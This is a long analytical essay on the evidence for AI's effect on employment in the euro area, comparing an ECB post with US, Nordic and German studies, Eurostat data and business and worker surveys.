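Critics doubt that AI is the cause. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) put their objection in the title of their paper, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that exposure to generative AI is strongly correlated with working from home, which also spread after the pandemic and may have made firms less willing to train beginners. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) raises a similar concern about the business cycle, since exposed occupations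 may also be more sensitive to a slowdown. The same paper cites work by Chandar, one of the three authors of the payroll study, who found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the official US household survey.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer several of these objections. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. They report that by November 2022, after the earlier deterioration, exposed young workers were roughly back at their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later decline was more than a return to normal.

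But they also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, which suggests that part of it reflects a weaker market for graduates in general. They add that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Their estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of model. They present their results as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect. A review by Brookings, *Research on AI and the labor market*, goes further and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

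A general downturn doesn't easily explain why the losses are concentrated among the young and in occupations where AI does the work itself. So AI probably accounts for some of the 19% gap, but there is no good basis for attributing all of it to AI.

### The same test in Sweden, Finland and Germany

Economists in Sweden and Finland applied the American method to national registers and reached opposite results.

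Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used monthly employer declarations covering every employment relationship in Sweden, which is in the EU but not the euro area, up to June 2025. Within the same firms, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed ones by early 2025. The fall was 4.9% for those aged 26 to 30, while employment of workers over 50 rose by 1.3%. The two groups of occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT, but Lodefalk and colleagues report that the differences were small and ran in the opposite direction.

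They also found that Swedish job advertisements began to fall when Sweden's central bank raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. They attribute the fall to monetary policy and think AI has affected who gets hired rather than how many people are hired.

Finland is in the euro area, which makes its results more relevant to the ECB post. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, analysed data on about 1.3 million private-sector employees for each month up to September 2025. They used the same exposure rating as the American study. The rating counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time the task takes at comparable quality.

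The number of employees aged 22 to 30 fell slightly after 2022, but in much the same way in exposed and unexposed occupations. Three alternative measures of exposure, based on people's actual use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, gave the same result. When Kauhanen and Rouvinen compared occupations within the same firms, employment of young workers had, if anything, risen in the more exposed occupations. That comparison covers only firms with at least ten employees in the age group each month, so it provides little evidence about the small firms that make up most of the ECB's sample.

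The Finnish data run three months longer than the Swedish data, so a shorter study period does not explain why the Finnish results differ. The two teams used different exposure ratings, and the Finnish data leave out the public sector. Either could contribute to the difference, but neither team tested this.

Evidence for Germany, the largest economy in the euro area, is less detailed. According to heise online's *Federal Government*, the federal government in February 2026 cited studies by the Institute for Employment Research that found no significant decline among young employees attributable to language models. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite Storm and colleagues (2025), who found no meaningful displacement in Germany on average. Workers with deep knowledge of their field gained, but non-experts, who often include juniors, faced a higher risk of displacement. Beginners in the euro area can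 therefore also lose out even when the average effect is close to zero.

### Two Danish studies

None of these studies of young workers measures whether a worker's employer uses AI. Denmark, which is in the EU but not the euro area, has data that link workers to their employers' use of AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. The two economists linked the answers to monthly records of jobs, hours and pay. They then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

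They found no difference in total hours and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment had declined in several of the exposed occupations, as in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at the others. Even the largest decline compatible with their estimates would explain little of the national one. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and each could have lost at most about 0.33 percentage points of its early-career share because of them:

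0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The early-career share fell by about 0.6 percentage points from around 8%, so encouraging chatbot use could account for at most about a quarter of the fall.

Firms seem to have adapted to the technology by rearranging work. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users had entirely new tasks where the employer promoted chatbots, compared with about 8% where it did not. Common new tasks included checking AI's output and fitting it into the firm's routines, similar to the new work at the kitchen firm.

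The comparison would miss any effect that hits both kinds of workplace equally, such as firms everywhere no longer recruiting juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers are small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of hours in the whole economy. That is good evidence against a large loss of work in these occupations, but they could still have fewer juniors and more seniors. The two groups also differ less than it seems, because about 41% of workers had used chatbots even where employers took no initiative.

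Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), three economists at Denmark's central bank, found a very different result in the same country. *Prompting Change* links a survey of about 4,000 firms to monthly employment records for 2018 to 2025. It compares firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never adopted it, after removing each firm's earlier growth trend. Within two years, the adopters' employment was about 8% below trend. The shortfall was concentrated among workers under 30 and the highly educated, and arose because firms hired less, not because more workers left.

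Employment at adopters fell below its earlier trend but still grew, as it did at non-adopters, so many adopters could truthfully have told an ECB interviewer that their headcount had increased. The result also depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. If adopters had grown unusually fast during the recovery from the pandemic, a return to normal growth would look like a loss caused by AI.

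Bonin and colleagues saw no effect on total employment or on young workers as a group. Employment trends were good at firms that never adopted AI, and the economists suggest that workers found jobs there. In this case, the claim about the whole economy holds even though the claim about firms does not.

The two Danish studies are hard to reconcile. One uses employees' accounts of chatbot policies and ends in December 2024, while the other uses firms' own reports of any kind of AI and runs into 2025. The difference in results might come from the definition, the extra year, or the way each team handled earlier trends. Until someone applies both definitions to the same firms over the same months, the Danish evidence doesn't clearly support or contradict the ECB post.

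### American occupations at high risk of substitution

In *AI and the US labour market*, an ECB analysis published in June, Moder and Pommer (2026) looked at whole occupations instead of age groups. They divided American occupations into low, medium and high risk of substitution, based on both exposure to AI and how well AI complements the work. A computer programmer and a computer science teacher are equally exposed, for example, but AI complements more of the teacher's tasks, so the programmer is at higher risk.

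| Occupations | Examples | Change in jobs, 2019–2025 | Share of US jobs, 2019 | Share of US jobs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Economists, graphic designers | More than −4% | 35% | 33% |
| Low risk | Electricians, high school teachers | +13% | 23% | 25% |

The raw difference in growth is about 17 percentage points. It falls to about 15 when Moder and Pommer compare occupations within the same narrow industries, so that an industry-wide decline, caused by offshoring for instance, is not mistaken for an effect of AI.

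They conclude that AI has already moved jobs from some occupations to others. The evidence for that is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. About half of the period came before ChatGPT, although the gap has widened faster since then. The model also doesn't measure whether employers use AI, so any other change that hurt high-risk occupations within an industry, such as moving office work abroad, would look like an effect of AI.

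Moder and Pommer found no significant difference in wage growth between high-risk and low-risk occupations. They also cite Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who found no significant rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. These findings would be consistent with people moving to other jobs or new workers choosing other occupations. Moder and Pommer call the evidence on total employment inconclusive.

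The ECB economists also cite Hampole and colleagues (2025), who found that adopting AI raised overall employment at American firms, but with large differences between occupational groups. If European firms follow the same pattern, the extra hiring reported in the ECB post and losses in some occupations could both be happening, even within the same firms.

### Why Europe and the United States may differ

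Lebastard and Sondermann warn that European and American studies are hard to compare because the two regions differ in the scale of AI investment and in the extent and timing of adoption. They don't test whether these differences explain the results. None of the studies discussed here tests the effect of the scale of investment either, for example by relating investment in each country to later changes in employment.

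There is some indirect evidence on timing. Kauhanen and Rouvinen report that 20% of employed Finns used generative AI at work in 2024 and 37% in 2025. In one American survey they cite, use at work was 46% in mid-2025 and 36% that December. Finland had roughly caught up by the end of 2025, but most of its workers had had less time with the technology. If late adoption explains the Finnish result, the 2026 data should show a gap between exposed and unexposed young workers. This explanation fits Denmark less well. Danish workers took up chatbots about as quickly as Americans did, yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no loss of employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

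Employment protection is another possible explanation. Moder and Pommer expect effects to appear earlier in the United States partly because its labour market is relatively flexible, and Kauhanen and Rouvinen think structural and policy factors probably protected young Finns. Neither pair tested this. Denmark is again a partial check, since hiring and firing cost firms about as little there as in the United States, but the evidence is inconclusive because one Danish study found no effect and the other found a large one.

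Protection against dismissal is also a less obvious explanation than it seems. In the American payroll data, the gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and European law does not stop a firm from leaving a junior post empty. Strict dismissal rules might even discourage firms from hiring beginners while it is unclear how much work AI will take over. Sweden protects employees much more than the United States does, yet young workers in exposed occupations lost ground there too.

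Part of the difference may come from the data. The American gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, while the Finnish and Swedish registers cover nearly all of their target populations. A fair comparison would need to use the same exposure rating, age groups and months across many countries, and to measure adoption and employment protection separately. A handful of countries is too few to test all the possible explanations.

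### Employment in the whole euro area

The euro area had 176.6 million people in work in the third quarter of 2026, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026). That was unchanged from the previous quarter and 0.4%, or about 700,000 people, more than a year earlier. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.6% and employment up by 0.1%* (2026) recorded annual growth of 0.5% in each of the two previous quarters, so employment growth has slowed only slightly.

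Unemployment has risen at the same time, which is possible because more people are in work or looking for it. The October figures come from Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026).

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, all ages | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Unemployment rate, under 25 | 15.2% | 15.7% |
| Unemployed people, all ages | 11.13 million | 11.63 million |
| Unemployed people, under 25 | 2.42 million | 2.54 million |

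The number of unemployed people rose by 5.2% among under-25s and by 4.4% among everyone else. The difference is slight and doesn't resemble the divergence in the American payroll data. But a similar divergence would be hard to see in these totals, because they combine young programmers with young waiters and builders.

Unemployment figures by country don't closely match AI use. Italy, where firms use AI less than average, accounts for about two-fifths of the rise in unemployment. In the Netherlands, which has the highest share of intensive users in SAFE, the unemployment rate stayed at 4.0%. But in Belgium, which also has many intensive users, youth unemployment rose from 18.4% to 21.1% between October 2025 and September 2026. Interest rates, exports, government spending and the number of people entering the labour market also affect these rates, and nobody can observe what they would have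 been without AI.

Even a substantial effect on young workers could disappear in the total. In Denmark, the 11 exposed occupations account for about 20% of hours, and early-career workers make up about 8% of employment. If the same shares hold in the euro area, and early-career workers are as common in exposed occupations as elsewhere, they do about 1.6% of all work. A shortfall of 19% among them, as in the American data, would come to

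176.6 million × 1.6% × 19% ≈ 540,000 jobs

The euro area added more than half a million jobs in the past year, so total employment could keep rising even with half a million such jobs missing. The net loss would be smaller still if other workers or other firms gained some of those jobs.

Unemployment figures would include only some of the people affected. Eurostat counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have looked for one in the past four weeks and could start within two. A graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer and works in a café counts as employed. One who stops looking for work and enrols for another degree isn't in the unemployment figures either.

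## How far ahead "not yet" reaches

The headcount changes reported in the ECB post all took place in 2025, in the autumn quarter for AI use and possibly in the spring for AI investment. The hiring plans cover the 12 months after the December 2025 interviews, through December 2026. The post has no data on 2027 or later, and Lebastard and Sondermann warn that their findings could change over a longer horizon.

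### Hiring plans for 2026

Firms that were already using or investing in AI had much the same hiring plans as other firms. Firms planning to invest in AI over the next year were more likely to expect a larger workforce, however much they planned to invest. Lebastard and Sondermann conclude that AI investment was unlikely to cause a pause in hiring during that year.

Like the 4% figure, this result is only about direction. In SAFE, firms give the percentage by which they expect their number of employees to change, but an ordered probit requires ranked categories, so the economists must have reduced the answers to a fall, no change or a rise.

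Ferrando and colleagues kept the percentages in their July 2026 paper. They estimated that intensive users expected about 1.1 percentage points more headcount growth than comparable non-users, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be close to zero or about twice as large.

Even taken at face value, 1.1 points is a small difference. For a firm with 90 employees, it is one extra person in a year. Intensive users have about 7% of the jobs in the firms the survey covers, so their extra growth would raise total employment in those firms by

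7% × 1.1 points ≈ 0.08 points

This estimate is consistent with the finding that current users had ordinary hiring plans. Most AI users are light users, whose plans differ little from those of non-users. The post's model of hiring plans also includes both current AI use and planned AI investment, so if intensive users were optimistic mainly because they were about to invest more in AI, their optimism would appear in the model as an effect of the planned investment.

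### Forecasts for three and five years

Surveys covering a longer period have gloomier results. The post mentions one by ifo, a German economic research institute, and Koranyi reported its main result. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives in four countries about the next three years.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Horizon | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
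| SAFE, in Lebastard and Sondermann | November–December 2025 | About 5,000 euro area firms | 1 year | Firms planning AI investment are more likely to expect growth |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia | 3 years | AI lowers employment by 0.7% on average |
| ifo, in Koranyi | Before March 2026 | German firms | 5 years | More than a quarter expect AI to lead to job cuts |

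The first two surveys took place at almost the same time, so new developments in AI can't explain the difference between them. Their findings about the past are also similar. More than 90% of the executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. In Germany the share was 95%, and the average reported effect was a 0.07% gain in employment.

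For the next three years, 63% expected no effect, 18% expected AI to reduce employment by less than 5%, and 8% expected a larger reduction. That leaves about 11% who expected an increase. The researchers counted each small effect as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%, so the firms expecting reductions contribute

18% × (−2.5%) + 8% × (−7.5%) ≈ −1.05%

and the firms expecting increases bring the average back to about −0.7%. The result depends on the value assigned to "more than 5%", which has no upper limit. If the firms in that group expected to lose 15% of their jobs on average, the overall figure would be −1.3%.

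Yotzov and colleagues calculate that a reduction of 0.7% would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs in the four countries by 2028. British executives expected a reduction of 1.4% and American ones 1.2%, while German and Australian firms expected much smaller reductions. The researchers suggest that more regulated labour markets may explain the difference. Because Germany supplied about 2,500 of the responses, the four-country average implies a German reduction of between zero and 0.3%. A 0.7% reduction in euro area employment would be about 1.2 million jobs, but the German answers suggest a smaller number.

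The ifo result sounds more alarming because it is a share of firms rather than jobs. If a quarter of German firms, employing a quarter of all workers, each cut 4% of their staff over five years, total employment would fall by 1%, or 0.2% a year. Both surveys also cover only what existing firms report about themselves. They leave out jobs at firms that don't exist yet, and jobs that arise elsewhere because AI makes products cheaper or raises incomes.

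Expectations can also change quickly. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years. By the following winter the figure was 1.4%.

### Why a firm can expect to hire now and cut later

SAFE asks how a firm's total headcount will change for any reason, while the survey by Yotzov and colleagues asked only about the change due to AI. A firm with 100 employees may expect to add six people over three years because its market is growing, but think it would add eight without AI. It would report growth in SAFE and a negative effect of AI in the other survey, and both answers would be correct.

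Most executives who expect AI to cost jobs may still not expect their firms to shrink. A reduction of 0.7% over three years is a little over 0.2% a year, while firms in SAFE expected their total employment to grow by about 1% a year.

A firm's headcount can also rise first and fall later. The kitchen firm, for example, might hire someone to set up its AI tool and later need fewer clerks. In December 2025, its owner might expect to have 11 employees in a year but only nine in 2028.

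Competition can produce the same pattern. If the kitchen firm is the first to use AI, its 3% price cut wins customers from rivals, so its sales might rise by 5% for each 1% cut in price. In the earlier calculation, that took the firm from ten posts to about 10.4. Once rivals have the same tool and cut their prices too, sales can grow only if people buy more kitchens in total. If total sales rise by just 1% for each 1% cut in price, each firm ends up with about 9.3 posts. The first firm to adopt AI would have hired and then cut posts, although neither the technology nor the owner's plans had changed.

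Job losses may be hard to see even when they happen. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected AI to reduce their employment how this would happen, and the firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. A firm that stays at 50 employees when it would otherwise have grown to 51 reports "unchanged" to SAFE.

### How well firms predict their own headcount

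Executives know their order books, planned retirements and open vacancies, so they should be able to forecast a year ahead reasonably well. Yotzov and colleagues checked this in their regular surveys, which ask firms to forecast sales and employment over the next 12 months. A year later they compared the forecasts with the actual figures and found a close match.

This supports the one-year plans in SAFE more than the three-year forecasts. The check covered ordinary employment growth over one year, where firms can draw on long experience. Few executives have such experience with AI, and more than 90% reported no effect on their workforce so far. *Firm Data on AI* warns that extrapolating from the recent past can lead to major errors in this area.

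Asking thousands of firms helps only with some kinds of error. Suppose 1,000 firms each misjudge their growth by about 10 percentage points, some too high and some too low. Their mistakes mostly cancel out, and the average is off by only about 0.3 points:

10 / √1,000 ≈ 0.3

But if AI improves faster than nearly everyone expects, and each firm cuts a further 2% of its jobs as a result, the average forecast will be wrong by 2 percentage points however many firms take part. If AI improves more slowly than expected, the average will be wrong in the other direction.

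Eurostat's euro area employment figures allow a rough check on SAFE. In December 2025 firms expected employment to grow by 1% over the next year, and Eurostat's count of people in work rose by 0.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Firms may have been slightly too optimistic, but the two figures cover slightly different months, and Eurostat includes public offices and banks, which SAFE leaves out.

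### What firms expected in June 2026

In the ECB's survey round of June 2026, firms again expected employment to grow by 1.0% on average over the next 12 months, and the median firm expected no change. This round extends the period covered by firms' expectations to the middle of 2027.

| Group of firms | Expected employment growth over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 250 employees | 1.1% (1.3% in the previous round) |
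| 250 employees or more | 0.8% (0.6% in the previous round) |
| Services | 1.5% |
| Construction | 1.2% |
| Trade | 0.5% |
| Industry | 0.3% |

Nothing here suggests that firms were preparing for large job cuts. Services firms, which use AI most intensively, expected the fastest growth. But the published figures don't separate AI users from other firms, so these expectations may have been unrelated to AI.

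A modest effect of AI would also be hard to spot in these averages. Among smaller firms, expected growth fell by 0.2 points between the two rounds. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to cause a yearly reduction of about the same size. But the fall among smaller firms could have come from weaker demand, higher borrowing costs or chance.

### What workers reported

The ECB also surveys households, including workers, in its Consumer Expectations Survey. It found that about a quarter of workers in 11 euro area countries used AI at work in May 2024. EconoTimes' *Lane Says AI Spending Supports Euro-Area Growth as Productivity Effects Remain Uncertain* (2026) puts the share at 26% in 2024 and 52% in 2026. In August 2026, 44% of employed respondents used AI at work at least once a week and about 18% used it daily, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains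 but fear job losses*.

Workers who use AI save a median of three hours a week, or about 7.7% of their working time, by their own estimate. If that is also close to the average saving, the time saved across all workers is

52% × 7.7% ≈ 4%

In the euro area, 4% of all work equals about 7 million jobs. Total employment has not fallen by nearly that much, so firms can't have turned most of the saved time into job cuts. Some of it has probably gone into extra output. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) reported that in June 2026, 56% of the workers using AI said they completed more work and 47% said the quality was better. The true saving may also be smaller than workers think. Those who saw no increase in output most often blamed the time they spent reviewing what the AI produced, and the survey did not measure that time.

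If the saving is even partly real, though, firms could later meet the same demand with fewer people. The kitchen firm can keep both clerks for a year after their paperwork has halved, and decide whether it needs a replacement only when one of them leaves.

Hürriyet Daily News reported that survey respondents in June more often expected AI to raise their risk of losing their job over the next year than to raise their household's income or improve their job opportunities. This comparison doesn't show how many workers thought they would lose their job because of AI.

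Employed respondents to the survey also estimated their chance of losing their job for any reason. The average was 8.8% in April 2026, up from 8.2% in January, according to Cyprus Mail's *consumer inflation perceptions jump while growth outlook weakens* (2026). Over the same months, unemployed respondents' average estimate of their chance of finding work rose from 30.1% to 32.1%. Workers were slightly more worried about their own jobs, but the answers don't suggest that people generally expected mass unemployment.

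Workers' fears are also weaker evidence about future cuts than executives' plans, since most employees have no say in hiring and may be reacting to the news. Workers' views also differ between countries. Yotzov and colleagues found that US employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected AI to reduce it.

### The ECB's speech of October 2026

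Philip Lane, who in March had called the evidence on employment inconclusive, spoke about AI again in San Francisco on 30 October, in a speech the ECB published as *AI adoption in Europe* (2026). Lane said that spending on AI adoption was giving the euro area economy a "significant stimulus", according to Europe Data's *AI adoption helping to 'reshape the euro area economy', says ECB's Lane* (2026). Firms had told the ECB in a survey that AI would raise their investment plans for 2026 by about 10%.

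This spending could support employment for a time, because firms need people to install the systems, connect them to company data and train staff. Some of that work ends once the systems are running. If that work accounts for part of the extra hiring in late 2025, that part may fade even if firms keep using AI.

Lane also presented a simulation in which productivity in IT services rises by 30% in every country. By 2030, euro area output is 3.8% higher and real wages are 4.3% higher than they would otherwise be, but IT sector employment is 4.4% lower. According to EconoTimes, Lane said the results depend on the assumptions and are not a prediction of what AI will do.

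With 30% higher productivity, IT firms could produce the same output with about 23% fewer people (1 − 1/1.3). In the simulation, their employment falls by only 4.4%, so higher demand for their services offsets most of the labour saved. This matters for the ECB post because the IT sector has an unusually high share of intensive AI users. The firms behind much of the extra hiring in 2025 could belong to the sector that later needs fewer people, while the rest of the economy gains from cheaper software.

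### Reported and announced job cuts

The most striking evidence of a change during 2026 comes from a survey by Littler, an employment law firm. According to Hürriyet Daily News, 28% of respondents reported workforce cuts linked to AI, up from 13% in 2025, and 32% said AI had reduced hiring.

Nearly 500 executives, lawyers and human resources leaders from across Europe took part. If they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 28% would be about 4 percentage points, so chance could not easily explain a rise of 15 points. But a law firm's survey probably reaches mainly companies large enough to have their own lawyers and personnel managers, and few of the small firms that make up most of SAFE's sample. The survey also was not limited to the euro area, and the rise could partly reflect a change in who responded from one year to the next.

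Littler's figures include cuts linked to "actual or anticipated" use of AI. A company that left posts empty because it expected AI to do the work in 2027 would count, even if it had not yet bought the software. Such cuts are losses for the people affected, but they don't show that AI can do the jobs. The company may have to hire again if the technology falls short.

In the German survey of January 2026, only about 5% of firms reported any effect of AI, positive or negative, on their employment over the previous three years. Littler's 28% is more than five times as high. Cuts may have become more common during 2026, but differences in samples and wording probably explain much of the gap. The 28% also doesn't show how many jobs companies cut. A company that cut five posts out of 5,000 and hired 50 people elsewhere would count towards the 28%, while SAFE would record a rise in its headcount.

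Announcements of job cuts by large employers need similar care. Allianz, for example, cited AI as a reason for job cuts before the ECB post appeared. Such an announcement is a plan, and the jobs disappear only when people leave. EU law requires employers to consult staff representatives before collective redundancies, and many companies prefer to wait for retirements and resignations. A company that announces 1,000 cuts over three years may report almost no change in headcount in the first quarter. It may also cut fewer jobs than planned, or hire for other work in the meantime.

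Even a completed job cut doesn't show that AI caused it. Amazon's chief executive denied that AI was behind the company's layoffs months after predicting that AI would reduce its workforce. A better test would be whether the company was using the AI system before it cut the jobs, and whether the system now does that work. Cuts made because the company moved the work abroad or lost customers would fail this test, even if the company told investors that AI was the reason.

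### How AI has changed since the interviews

SAFE's December 2025 question about AI did not mention AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents already existed then, but by December 2026 they could handle much longer tasks.

This matters for hiring because a firm can't easily remove a post if AI does only part of the job. The kitchen firm's tool drafts quotes, but a clerk still has to read the customer's email, check the measurements and chase the payment. An agent that did all of this reliably would let the firm do without the clerk. It might equally let the firm offer a service it couldn't afford before, such as redesigning a kitchen overnight, and hire more fitters as a result. Headcounts from 2025 can't show which outcome would be more common, because few firms had used such systems for long.

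More people are also using AI, so the firms that use it intensively in 2027 will differ from those that did in 2025. The first intensive users included many technology firms and an unusually high share of young firms, which had more reason than most to expand. Later ones will include more accountants, wholesalers and public contractors with steady sales, which may use AI mainly to save labour. If the ECB repeats its December 2025 question and the 4-point difference has disappeared, the cause could be better AI or a larger share of ordinary firms among those answering "significant use".
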